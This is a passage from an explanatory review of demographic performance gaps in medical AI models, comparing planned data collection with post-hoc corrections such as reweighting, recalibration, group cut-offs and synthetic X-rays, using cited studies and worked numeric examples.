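Ceccon and colleagues asked which fault in the training data does more harm. They damaged seven datasets on purpose, two of them medical, and tested the models on data they had left alone. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept everyone but labelled some of the group's ill patients as healthy, which imitates missed diagnoses. The gap here is the difference in sensitivity between the two groups:

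| Change to the training data | Chest X-rays: gap between men and women | Skin images: gap between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 9 points |
| 80% of the disadvantaged group removed | 3 points | 11 points |
| All of the group removed | 6 points | 11 points |
| 20% of the group's ill patients labelled healthy | 9 points | 16 points |
| 80% of them labelled healthy | 40 points | 21 points |

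For the chest X-rays, mislabelling 20% of the ill women did more harm than leaving out all the women. In four of the five non-medical datasets, too, removing a group mostly changed little, while mislabelling its members often widened the performance gap a great deal. The exception was a set of income records, where the performance gap between men and women stayed at 9 points when the researchers removed 80% of the women but reached 21 when they removed them all. As in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, including a few members of a group can matter much more than adding more.

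Wrong labels did the most harm where the model could tell the groups apart. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other data, and called the inputs that revealed it proxies (unlike the proxy outcomes discussed earlier). The second model predicted a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.998. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies from the income records, label errors had less effect on the gap. Proxies can't be removed from an X-ray in the same way, so accurate labels matter even more there.

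Only 14% of the people in the skin images had dark skin, and the gap was already 9 points before the researchers changed anything. Removing people from such a small group shows how little those few had contributed, but it doesn't show what planners want to know, which is what would happen if the group made up 40% of the data. The researchers also chose how many labels to corrupt, so the table doesn't show whether wrong labels are the bigger problem in a particular hospital.

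Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that when a fifth of a group's ill patients have the wrong label, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. Their evidence is thin. The gap shrank by more than a point in four of the eight comparisons, but most of those results varied so much between runs that they could easily be chance. In the chest X-rays, leaving women out still widened the gap by 3 points. A team that suspects its labels should pay for better ones, because a model can't learn anything from people who are left out.

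The paper also offers a data bias profile, a set of three scores that a team can calculate from its own dataset. They measure the difference between the groups' shares of the data, how easily a model can guess each person's group, and how much better a model separates positive from negative cases in one group than in the other. The last score is meant to reveal biased labels, but a disease that is harder to see in one group would produce the same score, so a team still needs to check the labels independently.

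### Gaps that no mix of patients closes

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, drew training sets of 2,000 records from 48,612 records of intensive care patients and predicted who would recover. They varied the share of one group at a time, defined by ethnicity, age or gender. As a group's share grew, its AUC rose or stayed the same. For age, some mix made the two groups' AUCs equal, but for ethnicity and gender, one group did better whatever the mix.

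Their theory explains this by noise. In a simplified model with one predictor, equal accuracy requires the groups' numbers to be in proportion to the variance of their noise:

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

If outcomes in one group vary three times as widely around what the data predict, that group needs nine times as many people, or 1,800 of 2,000 places. If one group's outcomes vary vastly more than the other's, no division of the places is enough. The researchers also tried a method that repeatedly tests the model and draws the next patients from whichever group it serves worse. To their surprise, this often picked more people from the majority. The rule explains this result, since the group that is hardest to predict need not be the smallest.

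In the same study, when the researchers could pick records from anywhere, adding members of a group never worsened performance for that group. When they had to choose hospitals and take whoever was there, as most real studies do, raising the share of some groups beyond their share of the test data lowered the AUC for everyone. Borza and colleagues attribute this to sampling by site, because two different methods of choosing sites gave the same result. Probably, a few hospitals with many members of a group came to dominate the sample, and so did their practices and case mix. Recruiting a group's additional members from several hospitals should reduce that risk.

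Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, found that the performance gap between men and women depended on the mix of patients in the training data, while another gap did not. They built training sets from 35,884 skin lesions, with equal numbers of malignant and benign ones, and tested the models on a balanced set. When women supplied a quarter of the images or fewer, the basic model performed better for men. When men and women supplied equal numbers, it performed about equally well for both. It performed better for women only when the training set included no men.

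For age, by contrast, the model worked best for people aged 50 or under whether the training set was dominated by younger patients, older patients or neither, and it generally did worse with each older age band. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and uneven pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin, which would be a form of noise. But the set dominated by older patients had only 2,348 training images, compared with 4,740 in the one dominated by younger patients, and this may have hidden some of the benefit for older people. Small differences are also hard to judge because the study used only five runs per mix and did not test for significance.

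Balanced training data also left a gap in Alzheimer's disease detection. Raumanns and colleagues describe an experiment, reported in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, in which a model trained on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men still performed markedly better for women.

Changing the model sometimes narrows a gap when adding patients doesn't. With the income records, Borza and colleagues found that changing each group's share of the training data had little effect except near 0% or 100%. Letting the model learn more complicated patterns narrowed the gap in sensitivity between women and men and tended to improve accuracy for everyone. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that gap came from misfit, which a team can address after collecting the data.

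### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest reason is that a disease can look different in two groups in one kind of image but not in another. Alloula and colleagues found that the share of women in the training data had almost no effect on detecting fluid in chest X-rays, but a noticeable effect in skin images. Raumanns and colleagues also found an effect in skin images. Men and women differ in skin thickness, body hair, sun exposure and where lesions appear, and any of these could change what the model needs to learn.

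The amount of data also matters. Raumanns and colleagues trained their models on about 3,500 images for each sex mix. An earlier evaluation of a commercial skin cancer model found no significant difference in performance between the sexes, even though the model had been trained mostly on images of men. That model had learned from more than 150,000 images, and Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the size of the dataset made up for the imbalance. A large enough dataset can contain plenty of women even if most of its patients are men.

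Data from other groups can reduce accuracy once a group has enough data of its own. Phloyphisut and McLean (2026), in *Transfer learning for genomic prediction in underrepresented populations*, studied scores that estimate disease risk from genetic variants. Borrowing information from European participants improved the scores for an under-represented population while its own sample was small, but made them less accurate as that sample grew. The loss of accuracy was greatest for traits whose genetic causes differ between populations.

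Experiments also differ in what the model has already learned. In the main experiments by Alloula and colleagues, even models fine-tuned on data with no women had earlier been trained on data that included women. The last-layer column of their table shows that the mix of the fine-tuning data had little effect when only the last layer was adjusted. The model's error was up to ten times more sensitive to the mix when they trained models from scratch or adjusted the whole network. A team that plans to fine-tune a large existing model should therefore expect less from balancing its own data than a team that trains from scratch. It should also ask who was in the data used to train the existing model.

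The answer also depends on how performance is measured. In the last-layer experiments on skin images, giving an age group a larger share lowered the model's loss, a penalty for predicted risks that are far from the actual outcomes. But the group's AUC barely rose, and its balanced accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that the extra data improved the predicted risks but did little to improve how the model ranked patients. A team that reports only AUC could therefore miss a useful improvement in calibration.

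### A pilot with a learning curve for each group

Planners can't infer the answer for a new disease or device from these studies, but a pilot study can give a rough one. The pilot would test whether group B's results improve more when the model trains on additional patients from group B than when it trains on the same number from group A.

1. Reserve test patients from each group, and use the same ones throughout.
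2. Choose the kind of model and the way of training it that the real project will use.
3. Train on a small set, then double group B's numbers several times while group A's stay the same.
4. Go back to the small set and add the same number of patients from group A instead.
5. Repeat every step with perhaps 20 random selections, and average the results for group B.

Here is an invented result for a team that wants to miss no more than 25% of the cases in group B:

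| Training patients | Cases missed in group B |
|---|---|
| 400 from A, 100 from B | 40% |
| 400 from A, 200 from B | 34% |
| 400 from A, 400 from B | 30% |
| 700 from A, 100 from B | 39% |

Adding 300 patients from group A cut the error by 1 point, while adding 300 from group B cut it by 10, so the extra places should go to group B. In the table, doubling the number of group B patients cut the error by 6 points the first time and 4 points the second, or two thirds as much. If that pattern continues, further doublings will cut it by 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 points, and the team will reach 25% with somewhere between 1,600 and 3,200 group B patients. All future gains would add up to only 8 points, so the error would level off near 22%. If the team had promised to miss no more than 20%, recruitment alone would not be enough.

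| How group B's results behave | Likely reason | Where to spend |
|---|---|---|
| They improve with B's patients and hardly with A's | The condition looks different in group B | More places for group B |
| They improve equally with either | The model needs more data of any kind | A larger total |
| They stay flat below the agreed minimum | Noise, wrong labels or misfit | Better labels, another test or a different model |
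| They stay flat above the minimum | The model has enough data | Only the places that testing requires |

Pilots are usually too small for precise forecasts. With 200 ill patients from group B in the test set, a measured miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is larger than the last gain in the invented table. Testing every model on the same patients makes comparisons between them somewhat steadier. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the curve that Rolf and colleagues use, they found that small changes in the data could alter the fit completely, especially for groups that gained little. A pilot can help distinguish a steep curve from a flat one, but any exact number is best treated as a guess. Running the same test on a large public dataset with the same kind of measurement will often give a better curve, if the dataset records which group each patient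 belongs to.

Teams that plan to fine-tune an existing model can first run a check that needs no training. They pass the pilot images through the model and measure the distance between the groups' representations, separately for people with and without the condition, then repeat the measurement for random splits of the same sizes. A group whose distance is well above the distance between random splits is a good candidate for extra places in the dataset.

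### What resampling cannot test

All of these experiments rearrange existing data, so they test allocation but no other part of pre-collection design. When resampling raises the share of women in a dataset, the women still come from the same hospitals, with the same scanners and labels from the same doctors, and women who never reached those hospitals are still missing.

For that reason, weak effects in these studies don't show that outreach, new sites or home visits are useless. Those measures might bring in people whose disease looks different, and data from such people help most when the model has never seen anyone like them. Or the new data might add nothing the model hasn't already learned, and resampling can't show which is the case.

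The effect of better measurement also cannot be separated from the effect of allocation. The knee study described earlier comes closest, because the team changed both what the model learned to predict and who was in the training data, and each change helped.

### Comparisons between real collections

A direct test would be to collect data under two different plans, train the same kind of model on each dataset, and compare the performance gaps. Few studies have done this, and the closest ones compare datasets that differ in several ways at once.

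The oldest example is the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948. Borza and colleagues recount that it enrolled almost only White participants until it began recruiting a more diverse group in 1994. Doctors widely used the study's heart disease risk score, but it predicted poorly for other populations. Later researchers kept the same risk factors but re-estimated their weights using data from racially diverse groups of patients, and the new predictions were about equally good across racial groups. This is encouraging evidence for diverse recruitment, but the later data also came from different people, places and periods, any of which could have contributed to the improvement.

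A more recent example comes from genetics, where most studies have enrolled people of European ancestry. All of Us, a very large American research programme, set out to recruit a diverse population. Tsuo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *All of Us diversity and scale improve polygenic prediction contextually*, found that the programme's data improved risk scores most for the populations that earlier studies had under-represented. Because All of Us added both diversity and scale, the result can't show how much a diverse sample of the same size as the older ones would have improved the scores.

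All of Us also shows how much a single design choice can change who takes part. Some of its participants shared data from a Fitbit they already owned, while others received one from the programme. *11 million days of longitudinal wearable data reveal novel future health insights* lists both groups:

| | Used their own device | Received a device | Everyone with health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13,494 | 15,857 | 351,212 |
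| White | 83.1% | 59.3% | 55.9% |
| Black | 4.8% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| Income under $35,000 | 14.4% | 33.7% | 40.5% |

Handing out devices more than doubled the shares of low-income, Black and Hispanic participants, although all three remained below their shares of the programme as a whole. These figures don't measure performance gaps. To test whether handing out devices affects those gaps, researchers could train the same model separately on equal numbers of people who were and were not given devices, then test both versions on people from the whole programme. *American Life in Realtime* (2023) describes a registry of health data from phones and wearables, built as a fairness benchmark, that could serve as another test population.

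A team planning its own collection can prepare for a comparison like this by recording how each person was recruited, such as by letter, at a community event or through an offer of help with travel. It can later train one model on data that includes people recruited through outreach and another on the same amount of data without them, then test both on data from a hospital kept out of training. Outreach and ordinary invitations reach different people, so the comparison won't be as clean as a randomised trial, but it would test recruitment itself, which no resampling experiment has done.

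## Planned collection compared with correction afterwards

A team that finds a performance gap in a finished model can recruit more patients or adjust the data and model it already has. Post-hoc correction is any step a team takes to reduce bias once the data exist, and researchers study it far more than new collection. Liu and colleagues reviewed research up to September 2024 and found 267 papers on reducing bias in clinical AI. All the studies in their review used existing records.

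### What each correction changes

| Correction | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | How much each record counts in training | Every training record's group, and the ability to retrain |
| Constrained training | The goal of training, which now includes a small gap | The same, plus enough cases per group to measure the gap |
| Recalibration | The predicted risks of a finished model | Patients with known outcomes, enough of them in each group |
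| Group cut-offs | The risk above which the model flags a patient | The same, plus each new patient's group |
| Synthetic data | The training set, which gains artificial records | A large real dataset from which to generate them |

Ordinary training looks for the model with the least error. Constrained training adds a penalty for the gap between groups, and the team chooses its weight, λ:

$$\text{score to minimise} = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

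Suppose one model has an error of 10% and a gap of 8 points, and another has an error of 12% and a gap of 3 points. If each model's score is its error plus λ times its gap, the first has the lower, and so better, score when λ is 0.2 (11.6 against 12.6), but the second does when λ is 1 (15 against 18).

Increasing λ, the weight on the fairness penalty, does not reliably make a model fairer. In the chest X-ray experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), a heavier penalty for unequal error rates (departures from equalized odds) barely changed the AUC and improved fairness only a little. The penalty can also worsen something the team did not measure. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes a heart-risk model in which such a constraint evened out the error rates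 but made the predicted risks less accurate.

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks without changing the model itself. The ideal case is the invented group B from the first table of risks, whose scores were all 15 points too low. Adding 15 points to each score gives group B the same sensitivity, specificity and calibration as group A. Lowering group B's cut-off from 50% to 35% flags the same patients as adding 15 points. Neither step changes the order of patients within the group, so neither can fix a model that ranks them badly.

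Recalibrating each group separately takes many patients. If about 10% of a group have the outcome, data from 100 patients can estimate the group's average risk only to within 6 percentage points, while data from 5,000 can estimate it to within 0.8. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Barda and colleagues that recalibrated a heart-risk score and a fracture-risk score, each on more than a million people. The subgroups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had at least 5,000 members. Few hospitals have enough patients to recalibrate on this scale.

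Group cut-offs also require staff to know each new patient's group. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that an X-ray doesn't include that information, and Horsfall and colleagues note that some countries, such as France, often prohibit collecting data on race and ethnicity. Even when staff know the group, cut-offs may not remove the differences between groups. For a model that detects opioid misuse, researchers tried separate cut-offs for each racial group and then separate recalibration, and each step removed only part of the difference in missed cases.

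Other methods change individual decisions. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* covers seven ways to adjust a finished model's outputs. One of them reverses decisions for patients whose predicted risk is close to the cut-off.

The choice depends partly on who controls the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* recommends reweighting as a simple first step for teams that can retrain, and adjusted cut-offs for a hospital that has bought a fixed product. Researchers have mostly studied cases where the team can retrain. Of the 267 papers that Liu and colleagues found, 176 changed the training, 96 changed the data beforehand and only 31 adjusted a finished model (some did more than one).

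### Why reweighting adds no information

Take 1,000 records, 100 of them from a minority. To make the two groups count equally, a team gives each minority record a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.556, so that each group's weights add up to 500. Statisticians measure what this costs with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise overall estimate:

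$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{100 \times 5^2 + 900 \times 0.556^2} \approx 360$$

If a dataset has 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, reweighting it so that both groups count equally reduces the effective sample size to about 360, because half the total weight now falls on 100 people. Collecting data from 500 patients in each group would give an effective sample size of the full 1,000.

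Weighting does not make estimates within the minority more precise, because every minority record has the same weight. If 20% of the minority have the disease, 100 records estimate that share to within about 8 points, with or without weights. With 500 real patients, the margin would be 3.5 points. Copying each minority record nine times makes the file larger, but the copies still describe only 100 people, and the effective size is still 360. Copying also makes a model more likely to memorise details peculiar to those people.

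Reweighting can still help when the problem is misfit, because the weights determine which group's pattern a simple model follows more closely. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes an American study of postpartum depression in which reweighting reduced the bias between Black and White women more than leaving race out of the model did. The improvement may be partial. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* cites a comparison in which a reweighted model had the most balanced results of those tested, but its disparate impact was 0.52, meaning it gave one group a positive prediction about half as often as the other.

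### Levelling down

A gap also closes when the better-served group starts to do worse. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, with the same rate of false alarms. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, these are the two simplest ways to close the gap with cut-offs:

| | Cases missed per 100, A / B | False alarms per 100 healthy patients, A / B |
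|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 10 / 30 | 10 / 10 |
| Raise the cut-off for A | 30 / 30 | 2 / 10 |
| Lower the cut-off for B | 10 / 10 | 10 / 30 |

Both changes bring the gap in sensitivity to zero. The first does this by levelling down, which causes 20 more missed cases per 100 in group A and benefits nobody in group B. The second helps group B's ill patients but triples false alarms among its healthy patients. Neither makes the model better at telling ill and healthy people apart in group B, which would take a better test or more data.

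Measures of the gap alone can't distinguish these outcomes. A model that never flags anyone has a sensitivity of zero in every group and so satisfies equal opportunity. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several general-purpose AI models had small gaps between groups on chest X-rays but performed much worse than the best models in every group.

Matos and colleagues recommend a minimum performance for each group, which avoids this problem. In the example above, a minimum sensitivity of 85% would give a team no reason to change the results for group A, but the team would have to raise sensitivity for group B. The minimum also helps a team judge a correction, and the team can report each group's sensitivity and false alarms before and after the correction so that readers can see which groups gained.

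### How often corrections succeed

The most encouraging figure comes from a review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, in which 30 of 35 studies reported that their remedy reduced bias. The review's caveats considerably weaken this result. Each research team used its own definition of success, and none consulted patients or clinicians about how large a reduction would matter. All 35 studies were retrospective, and none tested a remedy in clinical use. The reviewers also suspect publication bias, since researchers whose correction failed may not have published their results.

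The review also lists the cost study by Obermeyer and colleagues as one of two studies in which no effect could be observed, although replacing the label there cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. The tally's exact percentage means little if it counts the best-documented success in the field as no effect.

The search ended in November 2022 to exclude research on large language models and similar systems. Tseng and colleagues searched up to October 2024 and graded the evidence more strictly. They judged 11 of their 16 studies to be preliminary technical work. The other five were better validated, mostly on data from other hospitals or datasets, and none had reached clinical practice. Several of the 16 dealt with rare diseases or rare errors rather than differences between groups of patients.

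Neither review compared correction with collecting better data. For that, the closest study is one of intensive care records.

### Adding records from other hospitals

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen considered a hospital that has used all its own records and wants to add data from other hospitals. For each of the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive care stays in eICU, an American database, they trained a model on 1,000 of the hospital's patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, retrained the model and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital instead. In another experiment, they added only patients from one ethnic group.

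Adding the same records often improved accuracy for one group and reduced it for another. At one hospital, adding records from any source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, adding records improved accuracy overall and for White patients but sometimes sharply reduced it for the remaining groups, even when the records came from that hospital. Adding more of a hospital's own records generally helped, although at least one outside source usually helped more.

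The researchers then tested three simple rules for choosing a source:

- Take the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Take the hospital with the most patients from the group.
- Take the hospital whose patients from that group look most like the target hospital's, judged by how hard it is for an algorithm to tell them apart.

With logistic regression and a tree-based model, none of the three rules was significantly related to the change in accuracy for any group. With a neural network that processes measurements in sequence, all three rules worked, but only for Black patients.

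A different quantity tracked the results much better. Mean discrepancy is the difference between the share of patients a model flags and the share who have the outcome:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \left|\,\text{share flagged} - \text{share with the outcome}\,\right| \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

If 20 of 100 patients die and the model flags 35 as likely to die, at least 15 of its flags are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 85%. Training on records from another hospital can cause this kind of overprediction. Suppose 10% of patients die at the home hospital and 20% at the other. A model trained on equal numbers from both, and unable to tell them apart, will predict an average risk of about 15%, which is too high for the home hospital.

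When an added source reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, because the discrepancy sets a ceiling on accuracy. But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee a good model. If 20 patients die, a model that flags 10 of them and 10 survivors has a discrepancy of zero but makes 20 mistakes. The team also can't calculate the discrepancy until it has trained a model on the new records and tested it, so planners can use it to reject a source only after obtaining the data.

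### Calibration in the same experiment

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated each model using 200 further patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group:

| Source added | Black: as trained / recalibrated | Other: as trained / recalibrated | White: as trained / recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
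| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

The researchers conclude that combining well-chosen data with calibration improves both the best-case and worst-case results. However, the worst case improved only for White patients. After recalibration, it was slightly worse for Black patients, by less than the variation between runs, and nearly 10 points worse for patients recorded as "Other". This is probably because most of the 200 patients were White at nearly every hospital, so the recalibrated risk estimates suited White patients. Recalibrating on a mixed sample can therefore widen the gap between groups that it was meant to close.

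Their other conclusion, that choosing good data matters more than calibration, is plausible but rests on a lopsided comparison between the best source without calibration and the worst source with it. They also identified the best source by trying them all, which a team can't do when it has to choose in advance, and some sources will have come out best by luck. At three of the 12 hospitals, about 7% of patients were Black, or 28 people in a test set of 400, so one more correct prediction among them raises accuracy for that group by 3.6 points.

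The study shows how risky it is to pool records from different hospitals without checking each group. But like the resampling experiments, it used only existing records, so it can't show how much a planned collection would have achieved.

### Adjusting the outputs of skin cancer models

The best recent evidence for correcting a finished model comes from Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*. They used three collections of skin lesions and combined an image model's estimate of cancer with facts such as the patient's age. They tested one correction before training, one during training and one afterwards, alone and in every combination, with three kinds of classifier. For each collection, they chose the best option by ranking the results on nine equally weighted measures of accuracy and fairness.

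Every winner adjusted the outputs after training, and two of the three also resampled the data. The table compares each winner with the same classifier left uncorrected, with gaps between men and women in percentage points:

| Collection | Lesions | Balanced accuracy, before / after | Gap in share flagged, before / after | Gap in sensitivity, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 1,474 | 83.7% / 83.1% | 9.5 / 0.5 | 8.3 / 3.1 |
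| HIBA | 1,163 | 83.9% / 79.2% | 16.3 / 0.5 | 13.7 / 8.6 |
| MIDAS | 913 | 68.9% / 69.1% | 13.2 / 1.0 | 5.3 / 7.7 |

The gap between men and women in the share flagged almost vanished, as expected from a method that forces the two shares together. Two of the four fairness measures in the ranking improve as the shares converge. Equal shares are a doubtful goal in cancer diagnosis, since men and women may have malignant lesions at different rates. The gap in sensitivity, which matters more to someone with a melanoma, shrank in two collections and grew slightly in the third. In HIBA, the correction lowered balanced accuracy by nearly 5 points.

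The results for skin type were more encouraging. In PAD-UFES-20, the best-performing correction reduced the sensitivity gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.5 points to 4.2, although the result varied a lot between runs. Rocha and Krohling could not repeat the test on the other two collections because these had no patients with the two darkest skin types, and a team can't measure or correct a gap for people missing from its data.

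The study tried only one method at each stage, on test sets of fewer than 300 lesions. Rocha and Krohling also describe MEDFAIR, an earlier benchmark of corrections applied during training, which found no substantial gain in fairness over ordinary training.

### Synthetic X-rays

Synthetic data seem to avoid the mathematical limits of reweighting, because the new records are not copies. SMOTE, the older technique, creates an artificial patient with values between those of two real patients. Newer methods generate whole images.

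Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained an image generator on about 68,000 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, each paired with the radiologist's summary and the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. For each summary, they generated eight images, one for every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups. Software checked whether each image matched the request, and the team discarded the 9% that still failed after repeated attempts, leaving 565,154 images.

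One study compared four ways of training a model to recognise diseases: on real X-rays only, on synthetic ones only, on a mixture, and on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards. The last did best, with an average AUC of 0.744 across test sets from five sources, compared with 0.699 for real images alone, an increase of 6.5%. The mixture raised AUC by only 2.7%. A model trained on synthetic images first needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000.

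The model also became more even in how often it called ill patients healthy. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank by 19.3% on average. At the Boston hospital, it fell from 26 to 21 points across groups defined by sex and ethnicity, and from 61 to 52 points across groups defined by sex and age, so most of it remained. The gap in AUC changed less consistently. For sex and ethnicity it stayed at 0.149 in Boston, and for sex and age it grew from 0.295 to 0.315 in PadChest, one of the outside collections.

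None of the four strategies used an unbalanced synthetic set of the same size. The model trained only on real images had been pretrained on everyday photographs, so some of the improvement may come from training on half a million extra X-rays of any kind, and the balance between groups may have contributed little.

A generator is also limited by its training data. This one was trained on 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients. It could generate an X-ray of an Asian patient with a disease that appeared mostly in other patients' X-rays, but if the disease looks different in Asian patients, it had few examples to learn from. Nearly all the discarded images failed the check on ethnicity, and the final set had 97,903 images of Asian patients, compared with about 155,700 for each other group. The disease labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, so if radiologists tend to miss a diagnosis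 in one group, that error would carry over into the synthetic images.

### Which remedy can reach which cause

*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* argues that the right correction depends on what causes the gap. Statistical methods cannot close some gaps without data from new patients. Horsfall and colleagues describe American heart-risk equations that gave implausible results for some Black patients. Researchers revised the equations using methods that reduce overfitting and data from newer, more diverse groups of patients. The revision worked, but the statistical methods were not enough on their own.

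| Cause of the gap | What correction can do | What planned collection can do |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too high or too low in one group, but in the right order | Close it, by recalibration or a group cut-off | Supply enough outcomes in each group to recalibrate |
| Too few patients from the group (variance) | Reduce it, with synthetic or borrowed records; reweighting adds nobody | Enrol more of them |
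| Measurements that reveal less in the group (noise) | Only trade missed cases for false alarms | Add a better test or another view |
| A model too simple for the group's pattern (misfit) | Often close it, with a more flexible model or reweighting | Little |
| Wrong labels or a poor proxy | Help only if the records hold a better outcome, or someone relabels a sample | Choose the outcome and check the labels |
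| Patients and controls from different sources | Reduce it by matching, with the loss of many records | Recruit both from the same clinics |
| A new hospital with different patients or devices | Recalibrate there, if the order of risks still holds | Include several hospitals and devices |
| Nobody recorded the group | Guess it, with errors | Ask |

Correction works best when the model already has the right information but uses it badly. Early decisions matter most in the rows where information is missing or wrong, because correction is weakest there. Many real gaps belong in several rows, and the learning curves and label checks described earlier help a team find out which rows apply.

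### Cost and delay

Corrections are far cheaper and faster than going back for more patients. Suppose a study of 1,000 people has ended with only 100 from a minority, and the team now wants 500. The figures below borrow AI-READI's payments and pace, which are $200 per person, visits of at least two and a half hours, and about 25 enrolments a week across three sites:

| Option | Main cost | Delay | Real minority patients |
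|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the records | A few days of an analyst's time | Days | 100 |
| Generate synthetic records | Computing, and weeks or months of specialist work | Weeks or months | 100 |
| Enrol 400 more from the minority | $80,000 in payments and at least 1,000 hours of visits | 16 weeks at the very best | 500 |
| Plan for 500 of the 1,000 places from the start | About 67 hours of extra screening questions | Slower recruitment | 500 |

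The last row assumes that the minority makes up 10% of arrivals, so staff have to ask 5,000 people about group membership instead of 1,000. It also assumes that the question takes a minute. The saving disappears if the group is hard to reach, since outreach, transport and interpreters cost much more than asking a question.

Computing is a minor expense. Moroianu and colleagues used about 374 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train the generator they chose and produce the images. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $750, less than AI-READI pays four participants. The 68,000 real X-rays with reports cost more, but a hospital had already paid for them.

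Correcting an existing model can be preferable because it is faster, even when new data would work better. If a hospital already uses a model that underestimates risk in one group, adjusting the cut-off could protect patients within weeks, while collecting new data may take years. The hospital can do both, as long as it keeps measuring each group's missed cases and false alarms in the meantime.

A team can also plan for correction when it plans data collection. Estimating a group's average risk to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 patients if 10% have the outcome, and patients used for recalibration can't also be used to test the result independently. The sample-size plan therefore needs to include patients for recalibration in each subgroup, in addition to those for training and testing.
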